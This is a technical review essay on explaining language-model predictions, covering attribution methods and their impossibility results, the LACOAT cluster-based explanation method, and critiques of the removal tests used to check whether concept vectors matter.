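An attribution score for "trump" does not show which sense of the word the model used. Adding clusters to attribution is one way to show this. Attribution also reduces interactions between words, as in "not good", to a separate score for each word. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed these interactions or the logic that the network uses.

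Different attribution methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance. Sarpong and Commey trace such disagreements to five choices: how to represent absence, what to use as the baseline, which path to follow from it, how to alter the input, and what quantity to pass backwards through the network. They recommend reporting these choices along with the scores.

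*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that, for some methods, the choice between them matters less when the model is close to linear. The result covers methods that are complete and linear and give unused inputs a score of zero. For a smooth model, the scores from any such method equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the scores also change only gradually as the model changes, the remainder has a limit that depends on how curved the model's output is. For a linear model the remainder is zero and all these methods agree. In "not good", the gradient times the distance gives −2 and −1, a total of −3, but the output changed by only −1. The interaction between the two words makes the remainder large, so one should expect methods to disagree on negation.

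Some criticism concerns using the scores to infer which inputs are related to the outcome in the world, rather than which inputs the model uses. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that integrated gradients, SHAP and other methods give weight to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome the model predicts. For example, a model may subtract background noise from a measurement to get a cleaner signal. The noise then gets a score, which correctly reflects that the model uses it, but it would be wrong to conclude that the noise is related to the outcome.

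### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a score shows how the output would change if the feature changed. Suppose a loan model has one input, an applicant's credit rating, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. In one model, the output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant's rating, and keeps rising beyond it. In another, the output rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, falls back to 1 at the applicant's rating, and keeps falling. Completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases, even though a higher rating would help the applicant in the first model and hurt them in the second.

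Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. The theorem covers any rule that turns a score into a verdict such as "raising this feature raises the output". Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models where the verdict is true, that the rule reaches it. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models with the opposite behaviour, that the rule rejects it. For every complete and linear method,

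$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

Tossing a coin already achieves a total of 1. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously, that the baseline extends beyond the range of changes in question, and that the class of possible models includes certain simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition.

This is a worst-case result, and attribution might work better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks for each. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much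 better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing on the images. For integrated gradients, a baseline of zeros generally did worse than one that set every feature to its minimum.

None of these experiments used text, and the theorem applies to text only in part. A word is either present or absent, and if it is the only difference from the baseline, its score equals the effect of deleting it. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof also works for discrete inputs with more than a few values, which fits the case of replacing one token with another. Even with two words that are either present or absent, the functions $g - 2ng$ and $-n$ get the same scores but respond differently to edits. Attribution is therefore safer for choosing which edits to try than for predicting their results.

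Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model many times. For ten continuous features and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, they estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. Text can require far fewer queries. Testing every combination of "not" and "good" being present or absent takes four queries, and doing the same for ten words takes 1,024.

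### Replies to the theorem

Later papers have mostly looked for conditions under which attribution is informative instead of disputing the theorem. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) extends the pessimistic conclusion to plain gradients. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set than the prediction alone does. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Both become informative if the user knows that the model is simple, for instance that its gradients and curvature are small or its tree is shallow. Another solution is to guarantee that the explanation holds for all inputs near the one being explained.

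*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a model does not use a feature if the feature's SHAP value is zero on every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur together in the data. A feature whose value is zero only on the examples in the data can still affect the output. For instance, "good" scores 0 in "not good" but 1 on its own, so looking at both texts reveals that the word matters. For tabular data, researchers can get the extra combinations by shuffling each column separately. Shuffling words in the same way would produce mostly nonsense, and a language model's response to nonsense may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

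Others give up completeness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity but build scores from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores a model's internal representations and weights, is neither complete nor linear because it only compares scores with one another. Adding 10 to every score doesn't affect its calculations, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. The theorem doesn't apply to such methods, but that alone isn't evidence that they predict the model's behaviour. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* instead changes the definition of SHAP to avoid known cases where it ranks features misleadingly.

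*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two features carry nearly the same information, a feature ranking can't be both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models, because those models can rely on either feature. This is a problem for a company that retrains its model and expects the explanations to stay the same, but less of a problem for explaining one fixed model.

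*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) proposes treating explanations as statistics that summarise a complicated function. Average income, for example, can be correct and useful, but it does not show how income is distributed. An attribution score also needs a stated interpretation, and the theorem rules out one common interpretation for methods that are complete and linear.

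### Attribution for generated text

A model that writes an answer makes one prediction per token instead of a single classification. The log probability of an answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum over these steps:

$$\log P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid \mathbf{x}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A linear method can therefore score each step separately and add up the results. Newer methods adapt this idea. Grad-ELLM, from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), combines gradients with attention weights at each step, then aggregates over the steps. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses Shapley values to attribute answers to tokens in the context. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the model's own conditional probabilities. This method has no parameters to set,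 but it is slower than some alternatives, and its evaluation covers eight models with only seven prompts.

Each step depends on the tokens the model has already written, so a prompt token can affect a later output token indirectly. Suppose a prompt asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Paris, and the model writes "France" and then "euro". If 80% of the credit for "euro" goes to "France", and 90% of the credit for "France" goes to "Paris", then "Paris" gets 72% of the credit for "euro" through "France". A method that only connects "euro" directly to the prompt misses this indirect contribution.

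*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows such routes through the generated text. The method's developers compared its graphs with direct attribution by altering the input according to the scores and measuring the change in output. With Llama and Qwen models of 8 billion parameters, the graphs did better in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11% on average. On mathematical problems, the average gain was 16%. This consistency is good evidence that intermediate tokens matter, though the developers ran the tests themselves.

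Tests of this kind can favour a method for reasons other than faithfulness. If the score determines the probability of keeping a token, a method with an average score of 0.8 keeps 16 of 20 tokens on average, and one with an average of 0.2 keeps only 4, even if both rank the tokens identically. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* warns that the first method may look more faithful just because it keeps more of the text, and proposes comparing methods at equal amounts of retained information. Other tests, such as those in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), delete a token by replacing its vector with zeros. Integrated gradients usually uses the zero vector as its baseline too, so these tests may favour scores computed from that baseline.

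Attributions are also harder to test by removing input when the model learned the same facts in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) attributes sentences in generated biographies to sentences in the input. It then removes the input sentences with the highest scores, has the model write again, and checks whether the new text still implies the original statement. Removal had a limited effect for every method tested, because a model can write plausible text from what it learned in training. For example, a model that learned a famous person's birthplace in training may state it with or without the relevant sentence in the prompt, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the model did not use the sentence the first time.

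## Explaining a single prediction with clusters

Yu and colleagues' latent concept attribution (LACOAT) shows both which words mattered to a prediction and in what sense. It uses token attribution to pick the important tokens in a text, then looks up the cluster for each one.

### From a text to an explanation

The method has four steps:

1. Cluster the activations of the model's training data, one layer at a time.
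2. Score every token of the new text with integrated gradients, and keep the highest-scoring tokens that together hold half of the total attribution.
3. Assign the activation of each of these tokens to a cluster.
4. Give a language model the text and the members of the cluster, and ask what they have in common.

Researchers do the first step only once for each model and dataset. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, it produced sparse and incoherent clusters.

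The number of tokens kept in the second step depends on how concentrated the scores are. If five tokens hold 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the total, the first two are enough because together they hold 55%. The third gets no cluster, although its score is not much lower than the second's.

A token in a new text has no cluster yet, because it was not in the data when the researchers ran Ward's method. Yu and colleagues therefore train a logistic regression classifier on the clustered activations, with the cluster's number as the label. For an activation $\mathbf{a}$, the probability of cluster $k$ is

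$$P(k \mid \mathbf{a}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{a} + b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{a} + b_j}}$$

where training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}_k$ and the constant $b_k$ for each cluster. The explanation uses only the cluster with the highest probability.

ChatGPT writes the description in the fourth step. Its prompt leaves out the model's prediction and the correct label so that they can't bias the answer. When Garg and colleagues rebuilt LACOAT as a baseline for their own method, they also used the 50% rule and logistic regression, with 400 clusters.

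### Token attribution as a component

Because LACOAT relies on token attribution, it can't correct a poor choice of tokens. If attribution picks an irrelevant word, the later steps may accurately describe an irrelevant cluster. In the "not good" example, "good" scored 0, so only "not" would get a cluster. A reader would learn that the model recognised a negation but not what kind of word it negated.

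Yu and colleagues point out that any other attribution method could replace integrated gradients. That might change the explanation considerably, because attribution methods often disagree. Sharma and colleagues, who applied the same procedure to models of program code, acknowledge that it tends to focus on syntactic tokens because attribution does. The attributions were also unstable for a model trained to detect compilation errors.

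To check whether attribution picks the right tokens, Yu and colleagues labelled a cluster as positive or negative if more than 90% of its tokens came from reviews of that class. They then counted how often the top-scoring token was in a cluster whose label matched the model's prediction. This happened more than 99% of the time at the last layer of their three sentiment models. But the output layer reads only the classification token, so at the last layer that token always gets the entire score. The result therefore doesn't confirm, as they claim, that attribution picks the right tokens. When they always chose the classification token instead of using attribution, the last-layer results were the same to two decimal places.

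Attribution makes a difference in lower layers. In layer 10 of XLM-R, the top-scoring token was in a matching cluster in 92% of cases, while the classification token never was. But 349 of the layer's 400 clusters were positive or negative, so a randomly chosen word might often have matched too. A comparison with randomly chosen words would show how much attribution contributes.

For part-of-speech tagging, the model labels each word from that word's last-layer activation, so the explanation is a cluster of words, such as adverbs that express degree or frequency.

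### Training sentences as an explanation

For a classified text, the last-layer explanation is the cluster that contains its classification token. When the cluster's other members are classification tokens from training texts, the reader sees five of those texts, chosen at random. In effect, the explanation is that the model treated the classified text like these others.

Explaining a prediction with clusters can help a reader judge it. In one case, the dataset mislabeled a review that focused on a film's shortcomings, and the model's prediction was correct. ChatGPT described the sentences in the cluster as "critiques or opinions", which supported the prediction rather than the label. However, this kind of explanation doesn't identify which words in the review led to the prediction.

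This method also works only if the model's activations form suitable clusters. Yu and colleagues trained BERT and XLM-R to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 84.0% and 84.5%. In XLM-R's last layer, 232 of 400 clusters belonged mostly to one class, but in BERT's last layer none did. A likely reason is that the differences between classes account for too little of the variation in BERT's activations to determine the clusters. Yu and colleagues suggest instead that BERT may not have learned the task, but that is hard to reconcile with its accuracy.

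### The less-than sign

In program code, "<" can be a comparison, as in `x < 5`, or a delimiter around a data type, as in `List<String>`. It can also begin the tag `<?`, which opens a block of PHP code. These uses are not equally informative for a model that has to recognise the programming language. The tag almost certainly means the code is PHP, and the type delimiter narrows the choice to a few languages. Almost every language allows comparisons, so a comparison should have little effect on the prediction.

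An attribution score doesn't distinguish between different uses of the same token. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, integrated gradients picked "<" as an important token. They assigned its activation to a cluster, whose members showed that the sign belonged to a PHP opening tag. A cluster with ">", "==" and "!=" would have indicated a comparison instead.

Sharma and colleagues regard a cluster of comparison operators as a sign that the model relies on a meaningful, general feature. That conclusion is doubtful for this task, because comparison is a meaningful category but weak evidence of which language the code is in. A high score for the cluster would therefore be a reason to suspect a spurious cue.

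The choice of layer matters here too. Sharma and colleagues score the input tokens, then look up a cluster for each important token's activation. If the cluster comes from the last layer and the output layer reads only the classification token, the activation of "<" in that layer can't affect the prediction. The cluster would show how the model represents "<" in the last layer, but the classification token may have received different information about it earlier, so a cluster from an earlier layer would be better evidence of what influenced the prediction.

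### A negative review classed as positive

Yu and colleagues' main example of a wrong prediction is a negative film review containing the phrase "laughing stock", which BERT classed as positive. At the last layer, the explanation came from the cluster to which the logistic regression assigned the review's classification token. The five training sentences shown from that cluster were mixed in sentiment, with favourable phrases such as "manages to charm" alongside the unfavourable "never quite lives up to its promise". ChatGPT reported no clear relation between them.

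Yu and colleagues see the mixture as a warning that the prediction may be wrong. That is reasonable, but five random sentences are a small sample. If 90% of a cluster's sentences are positive, the chance that at least one of five is negative is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. If only 70% are positive, there is a 17% chance that all five are positive, which would give the reader no warning. Showing the share of positive and negative sentences in the whole cluster would be more reliable and take almost no extra work.

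They then used TextAttack, a program that searches for small changes to a text that alter a model's prediction. Replacing "laughing" with "kidding" led BERT to class the review correctly as negative. The classification token moved to a different cluster, and ChatGPT described its sentences as expressing negative opinions and criticisms. (A caption in the appendix gives the new label as positive, which contradicts the main text and is probably a slip.)

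Yu and colleagues suggest that BERT had not learned the implicit meaning of "laughing stock". It may have treated "laughing" as a sign of a good comedy. The evidence comes from replacing "laughing" with "kidding". The cluster explanation showed only that the review resembled a mixed group of sentences, whereas attribution scores for the input words might have pointed to "laughing" directly. The replacement is not conclusive, because "kidding stock" is not an English phrase and TextAttack searches for changes that flip the prediction.

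### How often the classifier finds the right cluster

To test the assignment step, Yu and colleagues trained the logistic regression on 90% of the clustered activations and had it predict the clusters of the other 10%. For BERT, the right cluster was the classifier's first choice, or among its first two or five, in these percentages of cases:

| Layer | Parts of speech: first | First two | First five | Sentiment: first | First two | First five |
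|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 99.03 | 99.75 | 99.94 | 97.19 | 99.63 | 99.94 |
| 10 | 92.67 | 97.89 | 99.68 | 83.09 | 92.67 | 97.75 |
| 12 | 84.19 | 94.15 | 99.05 | 68.24 | 83.24 | 94.24 |

The classifier clearly works, since random guessing among 400 sentiment clusters or 600 part-of-speech clusters would be right less than 0.3% of the time. But it is least accurate at the last layer, where Yu and colleagues consider the explanations most informative. The classifier easily recognises clusters near the input because a word's vector there hardly depends on the sentence, but those clusters explain little about the prediction. In BERT's lookup table, only 50 of the 400 sentiment clusters were mostly positive or mostly negative, compared with 311 in the last layer.

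The large difference between the first choice and the first five suggests that most mistakes involve neighbouring clusters. Suppose an activation lies near the border between two clusters, and the values of $\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{a} + b_k$ for the three best candidates are 5.0, 4.8 and 3.0. If the other clusters are negligible, the probabilities are about 51%, 42% and 7%. A slightly different activation would reverse the first two, but the reader sees only the top-ranked cluster.

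Yu and colleagues attribute the crowding to anisotropy in the upper layers. An offset shared by all activations leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the crowding depends on how far apart the clusters are relative to the spread within them. The number of clusters probably matters too. BERT's last layer has 230 negative clusters, and if negative reviews vary gradually, many borders between those clusters will pass through dense regions.

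Using logistic regression as the classifier may add further errors, because it draws flat borders between clusters, while Ward's method can produce irregular ones. K-means needs no classifier, because the nearest centroid gives the exact cluster. Sharma and colleagues still train a logistic regression on K-means clusters, which can only add errors.

According to the sentiment figures, a reader who is shown only one cluster sees the wrong one in almost one explanation in three. In about four fifths of those cases, the right cluster is among the next four candidates. The mistake is harmless if both clusters contain, say, complaints about weak plots, but misleading if one contains complaints about plots and the other complaints about acting, even though both fit a negative prediction. In the "laughing stock" example, the classification token may have belonged to a neighbouring cluster with a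 clearer theme. Showing several candidates with their probabilities would reveal how uncertain the assignment is.

Accuracy also varies between models and tasks. At the last layer, the classifier's first choice was right in 55.3% of cases for XLM-R on sentiment and 81.4% for RoBERTa on toxic comments. All these figures could be lower on new texts, because the test activations came from the same data as the training activations and had helped to form the clusters.

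A classifier can be highly accurate even when the clusters are uninformative. For the chat version of Llama-2, Yu and colleagues clustered only the last token of each prompt. In the lookup table, the classifier's first choice was right in 97.55% of cases, and counting its first two or first five choices did not raise that figure. This is probably because every prompt ended with the same token, which made the starting vectors practically identical. Ward's method would then produce one huge cluster and 399 tiny ones, and a classifier that always chose the huge one would be right almost every time. The class labels support this explanation, since 399 of the clusters each contain a single class and only one is mixed. At layer 4, the classifier was right in 19.9% of cases.

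### Faults in the generated description

The description is the easiest part of a LACOAT explanation to read, but it can misstate or omit what the cluster shows. One model tagged "deputy" as a noun where it was an adjective. The cluster contained both nouns and adjectives, which should have made a reader suspicious, but ChatGPT described all the words as nouns. In another case, a model wrongly tagged a word as a singular noun, although most words in the cluster were plural nouns. ChatGPT's description did not mention their grammatical form.

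For wrong predictions, ChatGPT mostly reported that it found no relationship between the text and the cluster. This could alert a reader to a problem but not identify it, because the cluster may have no theme, the logistic regression may have chosen the wrong cluster, or ChatGPT may have missed the connection.

Telling ChatGPT the predicted label made matters worse, because it then explained how the text and the cluster fitted the label even when the label was wrong. Yu and colleagues avoid this by withholding the label, so the description covers only what the text and the cluster have in common. The description doesn't explain how that common theme led to the prediction, and the theme may be irrelevant to the task. For example, several positive reviews might all be about romantic comedies.

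Sharma and colleagues' prompt does state the programming language, and asks whether and why the cluster helps to predict it. Given what happened when ChatGPT knew the label, there is reason to expect the language model to produce a convincing justification even for a wrong answer. Researchers could test this by naming the wrong language in the prompt and counting how many responses still describe the cluster as supporting it.

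Sometimes the description suggests a useful hypothesis. RoBERTa classified a harmless comment with religious terms as toxic, and the comment's cluster contained insults and slurs. In ChatGPT's description, the comment and the cluster also shared a context of religion and culture. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate religion with toxicity. Replacing the religious terms with neutral ones would test this directly.

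Yu and colleagues also warn that the descriptions depend on the wording of the prompt, which makes them hard to reproduce. They suggest combining the output of several language models. This should reduce random errors, but models with similar training may agree on a plausible theme that is wrong. A better check would be to give the models a text with a randomly chosen cluster and see how often they still describe a connection.

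## Removal tests: does the model use what the explanation names?

If a model relies on something, removing it should change the prediction. Researchers test token attribution by deleting words from the text, and they test clusters by removing a concept vector from an activation. But almost any large edit can change a prediction, so the effect is informative only when compared with that of a comparable edit that removes something else.

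### Deleting words

Let $F(\mathbf{x})$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted label for a text $\mathbf{x}$, and let $R$ be the tokens that an explanation highlights. Two scores are common:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(\mathbf{x}) - F(\mathbf{x} \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = F(\mathbf{x}) - F(R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting the highlighted tokens, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, and should be close to zero.

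Suppose a model is 90% sure that "The plot is dull and the acting is awful" is a negative review, and an explanation highlights "dull" and "awful". If removing those two words lowers the probability to 55%, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.35. If keeping only those two words lowers it to 85%, sufficiency is the drop of 0.05.

The two scores can disagree. In the earlier "not good" example, the output was −1. Deleting "not" raises it to 1, and keeping only "not" gives 0, so "not" is necessary for the output but not sufficient. Redundant words cause the opposite problem. If "dull" alone would make the model 90% sure, deleting only "awful" changes nothing, even if the model uses both words.

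The main objection to removal tests is that the edited text is unnatural. "The plot is and the acting is" is ungrammatical, and the training data contained little text like it. A drop in probability may therefore come from the broken grammar instead of the missing opinion. Deleting the same number of random words is only a partial control, because those words are often "the" or "is", and deleting them damages a sentence differently. Replacing "dull" with "long" keeps the grammar intact but adds new content, which may have its own effect.

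### Subtraction and projection

To remove a cluster with centroid $\mathbf{v}$ from an activation $\mathbf{h}$, researchers either subtract the centroid or project its direction out:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{sub}} = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{proj}} = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}\, \mathbf{v}$$

For $\mathbf{h} = (3, 1)$ and $\mathbf{v} = (2, 0)$, subtraction gives (1, 1). For projection, $\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{v} = 6$ and $\|\mathbf{v}\|^2 = 4$, so we subtract $1.5\mathbf{v}$ and get (0, 1). Subtraction leaves a third of the activation's component along $\mathbf{v}$, while projection removes all of it. If the centroid were (4, 0), subtraction would overshoot to (−1, 1), but projection would still give (0, 1).

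Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, show that projection is the smallest edit that removes a linear concept, one whose strength is the dot product $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h}$. The edit has to bring this product to zero. Moving at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$ makes the edit longer without changing the product, so the shortest edit runs along $\mathbf{v}$.

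However, a cluster is a region, and a much smaller edit can move an activation out of it. Suppose K-means has centroids at (2, 0) and (2, 4). Moving the activation (3, 1) by 1 takes it to the border between the clusters, at (3, 2), whereas projection moves it by 3. Li and colleagues warn that different concepts may need different amounts of change, which makes them hard to compare fairly.

### What LACOAT's test removes

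Yu and colleagues tested LACOAT in RoBERTa's last layer. For each text, they took the cluster that served as the explanation, subtracted its centroid from the classification token's activation, and reran the prediction. For comparison, they subtracted five random vectors of the same length and averaged the results.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removal | Labels changed | Labels changed by random vectors |
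|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.31% | 55.91% | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.55% | 51.78% | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| Inference between sentences | 87.69% | 82.08% | 8.83% | 0.55% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the concept vectors play a crucial role in the model's decisions. The difference from random vectors is huge, but random vectors are a very weak comparison. In $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction averages $1/d$. With RoBERTa's 768 dimensions, a typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. A random vector therefore moves the activation by only about 4% of its length along whichever direction separates the labels. The centroid, by contrast, is an average of activations similar to the one under test, so it points in much the same direction.

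*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) confirms that projecting out random directions removes little. For each concept, it projected out the concept's direction and, for comparison, ten random directions, and measured how well the activations still separated texts with and without the concept. Across 472 pairs of concept and model, the concept's direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, while random directions reduced it by about $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of values in an activation. The median ratio between the two reductions was 2,552. The ratio is large because $1/d$ is small; for $d = 4,096$, two thirds divided by $1/d$ is about 2,700. The 66.3% average also leaves out pairs in which removing the concept's direction failed to reduce the separation.

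A more serious problem with LACOAT's test is that the centroid may contain the label itself. In RoBERTa's last layer, 380 of the 400 sentiment clusters belonged almost entirely to one class, as did 99% of the toxicity clusters. Subtracting the centroid of such a cluster removes everything its members have in common, including their class.

Suppose the first number of an activation represents a review's verdict (positive means favourable) and the second represents the film's genre. The centroid of favourable reviews of romantic comedies is (2, 1), and two of these reviews lie at (2.1, 0.9) and (1.9, 1.1). Subtracting the centroid leaves (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), so the first review barely keeps its favourable label and the second loses it. Half of the labels change even though the genre had no influence on the prediction.

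The results for sentiment and toxicity fit this account. RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 56% and 52%, close to the 50% expected from a model with no information about two equally common classes. This shows that the centroids contain information the output layer needs, but any average of texts from the same class might contain it too.

The removal changed far fewer labels on inference between sentences. Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information is spread over several concepts. Alternatively, RoBERTa's clusters may have mixed the classes, as all of BERT's last-layer clusters did on this task. If a cluster contains favourable and unfavourable romantic comedies, its centroid might be (0, 1), and subtracting that from (2.1, 0.9) doesn't change the verdict. If RoBERTa's clusters were mixed in this way, the test mainly measures how closely the clusters follow the labels.

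### Controls for the class

Other subtractions could separate the contribution of a concept from that of its class. For the review at (2.1, 0.9), they give:

| Vector to subtract | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid of its own cluster | (2, 1) | (0.1, −0.1) |
| Average of all favourable reviews | (2, 0) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Centroid of another favourable cluster, such as thrillers | (2, −1) | (0.1, 1.9) |
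| Own centroid minus the average of favourable reviews | (0, 1) | (2.1, −0.1) |

Subtracting the first three vectors almost erases the verdict. If each also changed the same number of labels in a real model, naming the cluster would explain no more than naming the predicted class. The last vector contains only what distinguishes the cluster from other favourable reviews, so if subtracting it changed many predictions, that would be good evidence that the model uses the narrower concept.

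A third control is to centre $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ by subtracting the average of all activations from both before removing anything. Otherwise the test also removes the large offset that all activations share, and the output layer receives a vector unlike those it was trained on. Deleting words from the input has the same problem.

Yu and colleagues report none of these controls. The closest test is one by Garg and colleagues, who removed other learned concepts for comparison.

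### Concepts that link two layers

Garg and colleagues trained a codebook to predict activations in a higher layer from those in a lower one, for example layer 12 of RoBERTa from layer 8. To test it, they picked the token with the highest attribution score and projected the vector of its code out of the classification token's activation in the lower layer. (For Llama and Qwen, they used the average over all tokens instead.) A small classifier, trained on unedited activations, then predicted the label. These are its accuracies in per cent:

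| Model | Texts | Unedited | Random direction removed | Another code removed | Token's own code removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | 87.8 | 81.9 | 62.0 | 5.9 |
| | Toxic comments | 91.2 | 91.2 | 88.9 | 61.3 |
| | News | 72.8 | 68.8 | 28.6 | 9.9 |
| BERT | Film reviews | 82.5 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 53.1 |
| | Toxic comments | 90.0 | 90.0 | 86.1 | 73.7 |
| | News | 74.6 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 64.9 |
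| Qwen | Film reviews | 87.3 | 87.5 | 70.6 | 61.1 |
| | Toxic comments | 83.1 | 83.6 | 65.2 | 58.1 |
| | News | 88.8 | 88.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |

In eight of nine cases, removing the token's own code did more damage than removing another code. This is better evidence than a comparison with random directions. However, removing another code often did much of the same damage. For RoBERTa on news, it caused a loss of 44 percentage points, compared with 63 for the token's own code. This may be because all the codes include the offset that the activations share.

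The control also doesn't hold the class constant. Garg and colleagues sampled the other codes in a way that favored those farther from the token's own code. Distant codes are probably more likely to belong to a different class, and a nearby code from the same class might have done almost as much damage as the token's own.

Garg and colleagues' most striking result is RoBERTa's 5.9% accuracy on film reviews after the removal. With two classes, a classifier without any information would score about 50%. At 5.9%, RoBERTa gives the wrong label almost every time, and reversing its answers would give the right label 94% of the time. The result therefore does not show that the removal erased the verdict.

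The shared offset could produce such a reversal. Suppose the offset is (10, 0), a favourable review's activation is (10, 1), and its code's vector is (10, 2). Projection subtracts about 0.98 times the code's vector and leaves (0.19, −0.96), which looks unfavourable. An unfavourable review at (10, −1), with a code at (10, −2), ends up at (0.19, 0.96) and looks favourable. Centring the vectors first changes the favourable review to (0, 1) and its code to (0, 2), so projection leaves (0, 0), which is neutral. It is unknown whether this happened in RoBERTa, but repeating the test with centred vectors would show it.

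The classifier is also separate from RoBERTa, so its errors show only that the edit disturbed information about the label in the lower layer. RoBERTa might use other information, and its prediction might not have changed. Passing the edited activation through RoBERTa's remaining layers would test this.

Garg and colleagues compared their method with four others on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and none was clearly best. Theirs gave the lowest accuracy after removal in five, hierarchical clustering in three, a single-layer codebook in two, and two kinds of sparse autoencoder in one each. On Llama, the cross-layer codes had little effect, lowering accuracy by 13% in relative terms on film reviews, 6% on toxic comments and under 2% on news.

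### Codebook, K-means and hierarchical concepts

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* compares a codebook for one layer with K-means and hierarchical clustering. Its June 2026 version projects out the concept of the classification token, or of the last token in Llama and Qwen, and counts the predictions that change, in per cent:

| Texts | Model | Codebook | K-means | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
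| News | RoBERTa | 87.5 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| | BERT | 87.9 | 33.6 | 88.1 |
| | Llama | 35.4 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| | Qwen | 19.6 | 20.4 | 19.0 |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 45.6 | 48.2 | 35.0 |
| | BERT | 48.0 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| | Llama | 36.9 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| | Qwen | 8.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Toxic comments | RoBERTa | 43.6 | 44.5 | 47.7 |
| | BERT | 49.8 | 54.3 | 50.6 |
| | Llama | 13.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| | Qwen | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.7 |

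The codebook did best in six rows, K-means in four and hierarchical clustering in two, mostly by small margins. For BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained for the tasks, nearly all the figures are close to what guessing would produce. If the labels are equally common, guessing would change half of them on the two-class tasks and three quarters on news, which has four classes.

BERT's confidence follows the same pattern. Removing the codebook's concept changed it by 0.495 on film reviews, 0.479 on toxic comments and 0.749 on news. Removing hierarchical concepts changed it by 0.502, 0.480 and 0.748. Confidence would drop by roughly these amounts if the model went from near certainty to an even split between the classes, of which there are two for reviews and comments and four for news. Removing either kind of concept therefore seems to remove nearly all of BERT's information about the class,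 so the test can't show which kind describes the model's reasoning more precisely.

Differences are easier to interpret in Llama, which had no such training. The codebook had a clear advantage there on film reviews and toxic comments. But in the study's February version, which measured the accuracy of a separate linear classifier, the order was reversed for Llama on toxic comments. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points for the codebook, 15.4 for hierarchical clustering and 24.5 for K-means. The codebook's training had also changed by June, so the reversal may be due to that change, the different measure or both.

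According to the February version itself, a large effect may not mean that a concept is good. K-means tends to put centroids in dense regions, and removing such a centroid can change an activation a lot even if its cluster contains little more than punctuation and grammatical words.

It is also somewhat unclear which space the codebook's vectors belong to. The June version defines a concept vector as an average of the encoder's outputs, but the projection formula removes it from the original activation. The two spaces need not have the same axes. If an encoder swapped the two numbers of $\mathbf{h} = (3, 1)$, the concept vector would be about (1, 3). Projecting that out of (3, 1) leaves (2.4, −0.8), so most of the activation remains.

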